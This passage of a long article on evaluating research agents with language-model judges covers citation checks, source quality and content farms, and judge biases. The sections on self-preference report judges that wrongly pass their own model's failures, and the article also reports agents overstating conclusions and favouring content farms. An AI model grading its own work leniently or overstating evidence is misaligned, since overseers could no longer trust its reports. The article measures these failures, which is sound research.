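Six of the eight judges scored lower on relevance than a judge that does no checking. This was partly due to the prompt, which asked both whether the page was on the topic and whether it provided "supporting information". A judge that applied the second part would fail the Taylor series page on relevance too. Leung and colleagues report that this overlap was the most common cause of disagreement about relevance.

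On support, the differences between judges are within the margin of error, although the most expensive model costs 49 times as much per verdict as the cheapest. The researchers conclude that a cheap judge can be good enough. But similar F1 scores can hide very different habits. The published error rates and F1 scores imply roughly these counts for two of the judges:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
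|---|---|---|
| Supported claims passed | 94 | 61 |
| Supported claims failed (false fails) | 21 | 54 |
| Unsupported claims passed (false passes) | 71 | 12 |
| Unsupported claims failed | 438 | 497 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Balanced accuracy | 84% | 75% |

GPT-OSS-120B rarely accepts a bad citation but rejects almost half of the good ones. If both judges kept these error rates on an ordinary report in which 80 of 100 citations were sound, GPT-5.4-mini would give it a support score of 68% and GPT-OSS-120B only 43%. Low support scores like those in the May study could therefore come partly from a strict judge.

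Six models also helped make the labels by judging every pair for relevance and support, which produced 1,248 decisions. They agreed on 870. A human reviewer checked all the decisions and settled the 378 disputed ones. Two of the six models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the eight judges under test. GPT-5-mini came first on relevance, and Claude came first on support. On the disputed cases alone, Claude's F1 for support fell from 0.750 to 0.672, while GPT-5.4-mini, which had no part in the labelling, led with 0.780.

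Human review doesn't fully remove the models' influence. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), people's labels matched GPT-4o's in 56% of cases when they started from scratch and in 72% when they edited a model's labels. The human labels weren't necessarily right, though, because another person who reviewed the disagreements agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original human labels.

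Much of the disagreement in that study concerned partial support. Across other studies, too, agreement with people was lower when judges had to choose among more than two labels. Amani and colleagues' judges, which only had to decide whether a page supported a small claim, matched people 93% of the time. Hirsch and colleagues' method, which had six possible labels, matched people on 76% of 50 sentences. In *GANDR* (2026), a tool that checks legal citations chose among four verdicts and matched two law-trained annotators only 45.8% of the time. The tool and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked support but disagreed about what was wrong. Law may still need the finer verdicts, because a report can describe a law correctly but cite it for a point it doesn't support. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) treats these as separate questions.

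Goo and colleagues show how much the choice of checker affects a reported rate. They tested five on 208 scientific claims with human labels:

| Checker | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims failed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% | 72% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 69% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% | 63% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% | 61% |

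On one set of agent answers, the most lenient checker flagged about 3% of citations as unsupported, and the strictest flagged about 18%. The checkers also flagged different citations. In comparisons between three of them, one accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged. Combining their votes wouldn't show which was right, so the researchers recommend human labels.

Their method uses those labels to set how strict the checker should be. The checker gives each citation a score for how likely the page is to support the claim. The evaluator takes n citations that people have labelled unsupported, sorts their scores from lowest to highest and flags every new citation that scores no higher than number k in the list, where

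k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up,

and α is the share of unsupported citations that the evaluator is willing to miss. With 99 labelled examples and α = 10%, k is 90. The method then catches a new unsupported citation with a probability of at least 90%, provided that it resembles the labelled ones.

That condition is easy to violate. For their unsupported examples, the researchers first paired claims with unrelated passages from the same scientific paper, and these mismatches are easy to spot. The resulting threshold caught only 37% of harder cases, in which the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim. An evaluator should therefore take examples from the agent's own reports, including citations like the article with the wrong year's budget.

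### Sound citations, overstated conclusions

Checking each sentence only against the page it cites can also miss errors in how a report combines its sources. Suppose a report concludes that company A is the clear leader in research spending and cites a ranking that puts it first. The citation passes, but another page cited in the same report puts company B first because it includes the research costs of acquired firms, so "clear leader" is too strong.

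Singha Roy and colleagues call this smoothing. For each of a report's main conclusions, their method searches all the cited pages once for supporting evidence and once for opposing evidence or limits. A judge then scores how much the report overstates the conclusion, from 1 (not at all) to 5. On 65 research questions, 29% of GPT-5.6 Luna's conclusions scored 3 or more, as did 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. These rates may be too high, since a human annotator gave only 62% of the conclusions the judge scored 3 or more a score in that range.

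The researchers then gave Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 the full text of the pages the models had cited and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Providing only the pages or only the instructions helped much less.

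## Judging the quality of sources, and why search-optimised pages get through

A citation can pass every test of support and still point to a poor source. Suppose a report takes the three research budgets from a page titled "Top 10 Pharma R&D Spenders", which an unnamed writer compiled from other rankings. If the page contains the figures, it supports the claim. But the figures originally come from the companies' annual reports, and the writer may have copied one wrongly or mixed figures from different financial years.

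Search-optimised pages are written mainly to rank high in search results, and a site that publishes them in bulk is a content farm. A content farm can be hard to recognise from a single page, because that page may be fluent, recent and mostly correct.

### What Anthropic reported

In its June 2025 post, Anthropic wrote that people testing early versions of its research agent noticed that it consistently chose content farms over authoritative sources that ranked lower in search results, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding guidance on source quality to the prompts "helped resolve this issue". The post doesn't give the number of affected reports or the size of the improvement.

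Anthropic's rubric already covered source quality, so its judge should have caught the fault. The post presents the finding as an example of what human testers catch and automated grading misses, which implies that the judge didn't catch it. But this is an inference, because Anthropic published no judge scores for these reports. The judge may have given the reports low marks for source quality without anyone noticing those marks in the overall score.

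The criterion may also have been part of the problem. Judges had to assess whether the agent used primary sources over lower-quality secondary ones. A specialist's blog and a content farm can both be secondary sources, and the criterion gives a judge little help in choosing between them.

### How often agents cite weak pages

*SafeSearch* (2025), a study of search agents, used GPT-4.1 to classify 8,933 sites from search results. The model flagged 380 of them (4.3%) as probable content farms, mainly for shallow content, missing sources or heavy advertising. This is a rough estimate of how often agents encounter content farms, and they may cite them at a higher or lower rate.

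*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of actual citations. The researchers gave ten models with web search, from five companies, 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask experts about subjects such as medicine, law and programming. Of the 761,495 citations they could evaluate, 29.2% were to blogs and social media, 21.1% to company sites, 17.5% to official institutions and 8.8% to research.

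A GPT-4o-mini judge classified each question by subject and each page by type. A table approved by experts gave every combination a score from 1 to 5, and sources that scored 1 or 2 counted as unsuitable. For example, a personal blog might be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. The judge also checked whether each sentence reflected the page it cited.

| Model | Unsuitable source | Sentence misrepresents the page |
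|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 30.1% | 12.3% |
| All ten models | 27.1% | 30.6% |

Claude Haiku ranked far ahead of GPT-5 on citation support but behind it on source quality. For most models, the share of unsuitable sources was nearly twice as high in medicine, finance and other fields where bad advice can do serious harm as it was elsewhere.

Seo and colleagues call their failure rates lower bounds because many forums blocked the program that fetched the pages. The rate for source quality may not be a lower bound, because the method scores types of page and so marks an excellent medical blog as unsuitable along with the bad ones. The judge applied the categories well, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 against the majority verdict of three people.

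These were ordinary search answers. Long research reports may cite a larger share of unsuitable sources, since that share rose from 22.4% in answers with up to five citations to 31.7% in those with more than 20. Part of the rise may be due to differences between the models that cite many sources and those that cite few.

Models from the same company had similar rates of unsuitable sources, even when one was larger or reasoned for longer. Seo and colleagues take this as a sign that the company's search tool matters more than the model. But five companies is a small sample to generalise from. Better prompts also helped Anthropic's agent, so the model's own choices must matter too.

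There is much less direct evidence on research agents, and it is older. In *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025) had OpenAI's and Google's agents write surveys of language-technology research in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya. Both agents relied mostly on existing surveys and summaries rather than the original papers, and both cited sites such as Facebook and Reddit. The researchers rated the reports themselves, and the tools have changed a lot since early 2025.

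### How a judge can miss a weak source

The simplest explanation is that a weak page can still be relevant to the question and be cited reasonably accurately. In the data from Seo and colleagues, 19.8% of all citations failed only on the suitability of the source, so a check of relevance and support alone would have passed them. Of the explanations for Anthropic's case, this one has the best evidence, although nobody has tested it on Anthropic's own reports.

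In one example, all ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs. A judge that reads only the answers can't detect this difference in source quality.

The judge's prompt may also leave out a cited page's publisher, author and date. If it includes only the page's text, a content farm's summary of an annual report can look much like a newspaper's. In the closest experiment, from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a top model without the source text judged claims less accurately than a mid-priced model with it. A better judge may likewise be unable to make up for a missing publisher, but the study didn't test that.

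A page can also gain credibility by looking rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a firm's customer retention rate. One source gave an impossibly narrow 95% confidence interval, only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the flaw every time it reviewed that claim alone. But in the chat, it moved its estimate about as far towards the flawed source as towards one with valid statistics. Across the six models, impossible statistics added 74% as much influence as valid ones.

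A judge that reads a report alongside a dozen cited pages is in a similar position. But the experiment measured the models' estimates, not their grades for sources. Grading each source separately might help, but it could also produce false alarms, because the models criticised every valid claim when they reviewed it on its own.

Another possible cause is that the judge is given only the sources the agent chose. If the agent cites the best of three weak pages, nothing in the judge's input shows that a good paper was further down the search results. Azime and colleagues had expert-written surveys for comparison and found better and more recent work through ordinary Google searches, which shows that agents miss good sources. Neither they nor Anthropic measured how often a judge fails to detect the omission.

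Finally, the agent and the judge may favour the same sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models strongly prefer some news outlets, journals and shopping sites over others, and that these preferences are similar across models. The study didn't pair an agent with a judge. Shared preferences would also explain the choice of content farms only if models prefer them to better sources, and experiments with named sources mostly suggest the opposite.

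### Which sources models believe

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw two tables about a fictional person, place or organisation that disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth. The researchers attributed each table to an invented source and measured how far this changed the model's answer:

source preference = P(first answer, with sources named) − P(first answer, without sources).

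If naming a government agency as the source of the first table raises the probability that a model chooses that table's answer from 50% to 70%, the preference is 20 percentage points. Across 7,440 pairs of tables, each shown in both orders, models generally favoured government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government sources and newspapers to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

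Repetition reversed this order. When the researchers showed the table from one social media user twice and the government's table once, every model switched to the social media user's answer, with an average shift of 30 points. Giving two different users a table each had a similar effect (34 points). The models were persuaded mainly by seeing the text again rather than by learning that a second person agreed. When both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's answer.

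This may be one way that content farms influence agents. If four sites copy the same wrong budget and company A's annual report gives the right one, an agent may accept the wrong figure because it appears four times. A judge given all five pages could make the same mistake. Schuster and colleagues used short tables and didn't let the models reason before answering, so the effect may be weaker for a current agent that compares sources step by step.

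Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original order. Retraining a small model, Gemma 3 4B, worked better when combined with a similar prompt, cutting the effect by up to 79%. Evaluators who can't retrain their judge could group pages that copy one another and show the judge only one page from each group, although copies are harder to find on the real web than in this experiment.

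A high search ranking can add to the effect. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that a page's position increased ChatGPT's preference for its top-ranked sources. According to *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026), agents tested on the DeepHalluBench benchmark favoured evidence they encountered early or repeatedly. Search-optimised pages are designed to appear early in the results, and they often repeat one another.

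### Whether models can recognise authority

The preference for institutions suggests that models can tell, to some extent, which sources are authoritative. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *AuthorityBench*, tested this on 10,000 web domains. They used PageRank as the standard, which scores a site by how many links it receives and how important the linking sites are. Each list had ten domains, one from each PageRank level, 0 to 9. The table shows the rank correlation between PageRank and the scores that five small models gave the domains.

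| Model | Domain names only | Domain names and page text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.27 |

The models recognised authority fairly well from the domain name alone and did worse when they also saw extracts from the pages. Yao and colleagues suggest that long texts distract the models and draw their attention to style. The text did help with pairs of domains that had nearly the same PageRank, raising Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 36% to 75% when it scored both domains. When a model scored one domain at a time, adding the text changed the correlation by at most 0.07. The researchers always showed the domain name, so they didn't test a judge that sees text without knowing its source.

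They also tested whether choosing authoritative pages improves answers. For each of 120 yes-or-no questions on medicine, science and current affairs, they collected ten pages with a mix of high and low PageRank. Qwen3-14B answered 58.3% of the questions correctly when it received all ten pages, 76.7% when it received only the page whose web address it had rated most authoritative, and 51.7% when it received only the page it had rated most relevant. Choosing by authority also beat choosing by relevance for the other four models.

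The gain may be smaller in ordinary research, since the researchers chose subjects with a lot of misinformation and deliberately mixed good and bad sites. The result is still a good reason not to treat relevance as a measure of source quality, because an agent or judge that picks the most relevant page will often pick one written to match the query.

### SourceBench and its judge

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a judge of source quality. It collected 3,996 sources that 12 systems returned for 100 questions. The systems were eight language models, Google Search and three search tools built for AI. A Qwen-Plus judge scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures. To check the judge, two graduate students graded 45 pages. The table shows the average difference between the judge's score and theirs.

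| Measure | Average error |
|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.56 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.37 |
| Objectivity | 0.50 |
| Freshness | 0.91 |
| Openness about ownership | 0.54 |
| Author's accountability | 0.44 |
| Authority of the domain | 0.41 |
| Layout and advertising | 0.46 |

Jin and colleagues write that the error stays within 0.5 points on every measure, but their table shows larger errors for relevance, ownership and especially freshness. The 12 systems' average freshness scores range only from 4.06 to 4.74, a gap smaller than the typical freshness error on a single page. Averaging over hundreds of pages mostly cancels out random errors but would not remove a consistent bias towards certain kinds of page.

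The real errors may be larger still. The researchers chose the judge's worked examples from the same 45 pages they used to measure its error, so the test doesn't show how well the judge does on unfamiliar pages.

GPT-5's sources scored highest, with a weighted score of 89.1 out of 100. The other 11 systems scored between 78.3 and 83.4, with Google Search seventh at 79.9. Gensee, a search tool from a company where one of the researchers works, came third. GPT-5's sources also overlapped least with Google's results, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence that the best sources often lie outside those results. But Gemini 3 Pro came eighth, even though only 21% of its sources appeared in Google's results.

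The scoring can also favour a content farm. The first three measures count one and a half times as much as the others. Suppose an analyst's personal blog compares the drug companies' budgets and links to their annual reports, while a content farm rewrites a newspaper's ranking. Under the published scoring guide, they might get these scores:

| Measure | Analyst's blog | Content farm |
|---|---|---|
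| Relevance | 5 | 5 |
| Factual accuracy | 5 (cites annual reports) | 4 (cites a newspaper) |
| Objectivity | 4 | 4 |
| Freshness | 4 (18 months old) | 5 (updated last month) |
| Openness about ownership | 2 (no "About" page) | 5 (address, phone, management) |
| Author's accountability | 4 (named author) | 4 (named staff writer) |
| Authority of the domain | 3 | 2 |
| Layout and advertising | 5 (no ads) | 4 (ordinary banners) |
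| Weighted score | 82 | 83 |

The content farm wins because it can easily add contact details and a recent date. Under the guide, a page from 2012 gets full marks for freshness if its owner updated it in 2025, and the judge may not be able to tell whether anything but the date changed.

### Adding the publisher, author and date

The results from Yao and colleagues support showing the judge at least the domain name. An author and a date should help too, for example when a report needs the latest annual accounts. The size of the benefit is unknown, because neither Yao and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues compared the same judge with and without all three details. The poor freshness scores in SourceBench show that a judge can misgrade a page even when it has fields for the date.

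A source's name can also bias the judge. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, brand names changed the order in which ChatGPT ranked sources, in line with the model's associations with those brands. An evaluator can test for this by showing the judge the same page, with the same author, under different publishers' names. If the verdict changes, the judge is relying heavily on reputation.

The main objection to relying on reputation is that a site's standing is a poor guide to the quality of any single page. A personal blog by the engineer who designed a system may be the best source on it, and Anthropic listed personal blogs among the authoritative sources that its agents had passed over. SourceBench, however, automatically gives every .gov or .edu site 5 for authority, while an ordinary blog, such as the engineer's, gets 3 and a content farm gets 2.

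PageRank has the same weakness, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. A respected academic blog may have fewer links than a news aggregator. An education department in China had a PageRank of 2, but Qwen3-32B scored it 9, which the researchers consider the better judgment. The model also scored the discussion platform Tieba 6, although its PageRank was 0, probably because the model recognised the brand.

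Lists of rated sites avoid some of these mistakes but have large gaps. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) used ratings of about 8,000 domains by the website Media Bias/Fact Check and excluded unrated domains from its credibility rates. Such lists probably omit most specialist blogs.

Asking a model about an unfamiliar site isn't a reliable substitute. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), Llama 3.3 gave one site a low rating because it had no information about the site. Media Bias/Fact Check also rated that site low, but by the same reasoning a model would give any good new blog a low rating. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a test of agents on invented websites, left out medium-credibility sites because models struggled to distinguish them from sites of high or low credibility.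 A little-known specialist blog may look much like a medium-credibility site to a model.

It is therefore safer to treat reputation as a reason to look more closely at a source than to judge the source by reputation alone. For the analyst's blog, the judge could check whether the author has relevant experience, shows how the figures were calculated and links to the original accounts. A criterion for source quality could list these signs and the date the information refers to.

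### Naming the primary source

Evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty by naming the source they want. Instead of "uses high-quality sources", the drug-company rubric could require that the report "cites company A's 2025 annual report, or the matching regulatory filing, for its research budget". The judge then only has to recognise a document. This should work better, because judges are much more accurate on concrete criteria than on overall quality. However, none of the source-quality studies compared the two wordings.

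The evaluator first has to find the right document and also accept equivalent ones. Some questions also have no single primary source. For a report on whether two drugs interact, several trials and a regulator's review might all be acceptable sources.

For such questions, experts can list the sources they would expect. If they list ten and the report cites four of them, its coverage is 40%. This comparison can reveal good sources the agent missed, which a judge can't see from the report alone. But the agent may have found others that are just as good, so someone should check the sources when the score is low rather than fail the report automatically. Azime and colleagues used expert-written surveys in roughly this way but didn't calculate a coverage score.

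### Asking the judge to be more critical

A warning in the prompt is the easiest remedy, but it can make a model discount good evidence as well as bad. Pradhan and Goley instructed their models to check that each source's statistics were consistent. The table shows how close the models' estimates were to the dissenting source, from 0 (matching the other sources) to 1 (matching the dissenting one).

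| Model | Impossible statistics: before | After the instruction | Valid statistics: before | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting makes models generally more sceptical, not better at telling good sources from bad. The Sonnet results fit this conclusion, since the model lost about as much trust in valid statistics as in impossible ones. Opus did become more selective, so the conclusion is too strong for that model. An evaluator who tries such a warning should test it on good sources as well as bad ones.

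A detector for search-optimised pages might flag some weak sources before the judge sees them. *GEO-Flag* (2026) describes one for pages optimised for AI search, and notes that systematic tools for detecting such pages are still lacking. But an optimised page isn't necessarily a poor source, since a hospital may also want its advice to appear in AI answers.

### Sampling by human reviewers

Human testers found the original fault, and Anthropic still recommends frequently checking judges' assessments of research reports against those of experts. In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic writes that source checks should confirm sources are authoritative, "rather than simply the first retrieved". To check this, a reviewer needs the search results as well as the finished report, and should run a few new searches to look for sources the agent missed.

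A small sample is enough to find a common fault. If an agent relies on a content farm in one report out of ten, a random sample of 20 reports has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one such report. If it does so in one report out of 50, the chance falls to 33%, so the evaluator needs a larger sample or has to concentrate on subjects where weak sources are common.

Reviewers should grade the sources before they see the judge's verdicts, and the sample should include both reports the judge passed and ones it failed. The evaluator can then calculate how often the judge passes reports with poor sources, a rate that Anthropic's 2025 post does not give.

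## Biases towards position, length and a judge's own output

A judge is biased when something irrelevant to the quality of the work systematically changes its verdicts. To measure a bias, an evaluator changes only that thing and counts the verdicts that change. If the judge is comparing two drug-company reports, for example, the evaluator might swap their order or add a paragraph of filler to one.

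Some verdicts would change anyway, because a judge may answer the same prompt differently the second time. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, allowed for this by sending each original prompt twice:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the alteration − share changed by a plain repeat.

The researchers tested two language-model judges from 2024 and five from 2026 on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. They prompted every judge to ignore the order and length of the answers. If adding filler changes 12% of the verdicts and repeating the comparison changes 4%, the excess is 8 points.

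### Position

Zheng and colleagues described position bias in 2023. Norman and colleagues cite later studies in which swapping the order of two answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the excess from swapping was 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 points for GPT-4o, the two 2024 judges. The excess was at most 6 points for the five 2026 judges, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

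The same study found that all eight typed decision models it tested still had a position bias, with an excess of up to 24 points. These models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and a typical one costs about 1/37 as much per verdict as a 2026 language-model judge.

Small language models can have a strong position bias. Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 0.2 percentage points away from half, and Qwen 3 8B's was 19.2 points away. Qwen was also the most repeatable judge in the study, so asking it the same question again would produce the same biased choice and reveal almost nothing.

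Position matters most when two answers are close in quality. Feng and colleagues measured how often a judge gave contradictory verdicts when the order of two answers was swapped. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was 7% when the answers came from six models of very different ability and 25% when one model had written all of them. For GPT-5-Chat, it rose from 14% to 44%. These figures include random changes as well as position bias. Still, they suggest that a judge may be unreliable when comparing two versions of the same agent, whose reports may differ only slightly.

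The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order. The evaluator keeps the verdict if the same answer wins both times and otherwise counts the pair as a tie, which leaves open which answer is better. Feng and colleagues also had judges write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair of answers. That reduced contradictions by 16%, apparently because the judges had been changing their criteria from pair to pair.

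A judge that grades one report at a time can still show position bias if its prompt contains a list, such as the possible scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six open-weight judges one answer at a time and a list of five possible scores with descriptions. They rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every place. An unbiased judge would then choose each place 20% of the time. On one set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the score listed last 31% of the time and the score listed first 12% of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the score listed first.

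The bias persisted with only two options. Based on the published statistic, Gemma 3 27B chose one of the two positions roughly 59% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B did so about 52% of the time. The options were descriptions of scores, so the bias may differ for plain yes-or-no questions. An evaluator can check this by asking for "no or yes" instead of "yes or no" on a few hundred criteria.

When one prompt covers several criteria, their order also affects the scores. Moving a criterion up or down the list typically shifted its average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and by up to 0.8. Asking about one criterion per call, as Peng and colleagues did, avoids this. For the order of the scores, Xu and colleagues recommend averaging over a few random orders. Averaging over three different orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with people that ten orders gave, while repeating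 one order ten times gave only 8% of it. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect.

### Length

Zheng and colleagues also reported that judges favoured longer answers. The size and direction of this bias vary among current models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of the five judges preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. When one of the two answers had been cut short, all five usually chose the complete one.

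The 2026 judges in the study by Lukassen and colleagues went further in the same direction as Claude. Padding the better of two answers turned all five judges away from it more often than chance would explain, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. A test that pads only the worse answer would make a judge that dislikes padding look more accurate, so the evaluator has to pad each answer in turn. Whether marking down filler is a mistake depends on the rubric, since a reader may well want a concise report.

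Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges (below 0.011), and concluded that length bias has become much less of a practical concern. But a correlation near zero can also arise if a judge rewards length in some pairs and penalises it in others. They didn't vary length while holding the content fixed, and they tested only one prompt.

The result was very different for medical answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), judges ranked eight answers to each question, and doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Longer medical answers may deserve a better rank because they contain more relevant detail, and the study can't separate the effect of detail from that of padding.

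Evaluators can reduce length bias by comparing reports of similar length. If one agent's reports average 2,000 words and another's 900, the evaluator can give both agents the same word limit or compare only the reports that are close in length. Shortening the longer reports afterwards would be unfair because it could remove content that deserves credit.

None of these studies padded a single report and graded it on yes-or-no criteria. A criterion such as "names the three right companies" should be fairly resistant to padding, since filler doesn't change whether the names are there. But a longer report contains more passages that a lenient judge could accept as a near match. An evaluator can test this by adding filler to reports that people have already graded and running the same criteria again.

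### Citations and authority

Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which fake references swayed both language-model judges and people. In their own tests, they added an invented book, web address or quotation to one of the two answers. The typed decision models mostly marked that answer down. A typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the invented citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. The 2026 language-model judges were also less likely to choose the better answer when it had an invented citation.

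The judges may have been partly right to count fake citations against an answer, because some of the citations were implausible and a careful reader would distrust an answer that invents its sources. The study didn't test real citations, so it can't show whether judges would count those against an answer too.

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) compared real and invented citations by attaching them to true and false claims in law, medicine, science and general knowledge. Their models were answering questions rather than grading. An invented citation on a true claim raised the error rate of all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate rose from 32% to 47%. Real citations also increased errors on true claims for six of the seven models, and the prestige of the journal made hardly any difference.

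These results suggest that a citation can make a model doubt a correct statement as well as trust a wrong one. We don't know whether the same happens when a judge applies yes-or-no criteria. To test this, an evaluator could remove the links from a set of drug-company reports and regrade them on the criteria that don't concern sources. If the verdict on "names the three right companies" changes more often than it does when the judge regrades the unaltered reports, the links are affecting it.

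### Self-preference on criteria that code can check

Self-preference is harder to measure than the other biases. A judge may rate its own model's work highly because the work is good, or because it is lenient with everyone. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, deal with both problems by looking only at failed work:

ratio = (false-pass rate on the judge's own failures) / (average false-pass rate on the failures of unrelated models).

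Models from the judge's own family don't count as unrelated. A judge that wrongly passes the same share of every model's failures has a ratio of 1, however large that share is. If it passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5.

Such a difference can give two equally good agents different scores. Suppose both succeed on 60% of tasks, and the judge passes 90% of each agent's successes. If it also passes 10% of the first agent's failures, that agent's reported success rate is 58%. If it passes 25% of the second agent's failures, because that agent runs on the same model as the judge, the second agent's reported rate is 64%.

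Twelve models from five families both produced the work and judged it. The first test, IFEval, contains instructions that a program can check, such as "use no commas". Eleven of the 12 judges had a self-preference ratio above 1, but the result was statistically clear for only two. Objective criteria therefore didn't reliably prevent self-preference, though the effect on IFEval was mostly small.

The second test used 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests. Each test was one criterion, and the judge had to decide whether a program would pass it. Running the program gave the right answer. Eight of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1. These are the figures for six of the 12:

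| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 20 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −1 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high partly because it almost never passed other models' failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the same share of its own failures, 38%, but its ratio is only 1.7 because it also passed many of the other models' failures. Llama 4 Maverick has a larger gap between the two rates than GPT-OSS-120B but a much smaller ratio, so the ratio is best read alongside the rates themselves. GPT-5 is the most biased of the six by both gap and ratio, but it failed only 337 tests, and wrongly passing 128 of them would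 raise its overall pass rate by only 2.3 percentage points.

GPT-5 was also the best programmer of the 12, so its mistakes may be harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges graded them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in four of the five groups where it could be calculated, and zero in the easiest group. On tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed, the ratio was between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. Difficulty explains part of the ratio of 20, but a large bias remains. The evidence is weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, whose ratio fell to between 1 and 2 in two of the harder groups.

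Judges showed much stronger self-preference when they compared two answers directly than when they applied yes-or-no criteria, which partly supports using a rubric. Asking about one criterion at a time avoids order effects but produced slightly more self-preference than asking about all of them at once.

### Self-preference on medical answers

No program can grade the third test, HealthBench, which contains 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria. Pombal and colleagues therefore used the majority verdict of five judges, one from each family, as the standard. For each judge and model, they calculated how far the judge's score was above or below the majority's, then subtracted the judge's average difference to remove its general leniency.

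Gemma 3 4B scored its own output 10.9 points too high on a 100-point scale, and GPT-5 scored its own 4.6 points too high. GPT-5's bias is more worrying because few evaluators would choose a model as small as Gemma 3 4B as a judge, and a few points could decide a ranking of leading models. Not every judge favoured its own output, and the Llama judges had ratios well below 1.

The majority may also be wrong, and GPT-5, which scored highest on the benchmark, may sometimes have been right to disagree with it. But using the majority as the standard could also hide self-preference, because it included votes from each judge's own family. Excluding those votes raised the ratio from 1.54 to 1.67 for GPT-5 and from 1.00 to 1.26 for GPT-OSS-120B.

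Self-preference was slightly stronger on penalty criteria, where it means that a judge overlooks an error in its own work. When a judge graded its own output, the odds of too favourable a verdict rose by about 8% more on penalty criteria than on others (95% interval 1% to 16%). The effects appeared larger for criteria on communication and emergency referrals, but those estimates are very uncertain. An evaluator with limited time for checking could start with the penalty criteria, more because they often carry large weights, as in DRACO's medical rubrics, than because of this small difference.

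Ansari and colleagues tested newer models in a different way. They took 620 questions that practising American doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered all of them. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, unnamed and in random order, scoring them on five criteria and ranking them from best to worst. The main measure was

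rank bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the answer's own model).

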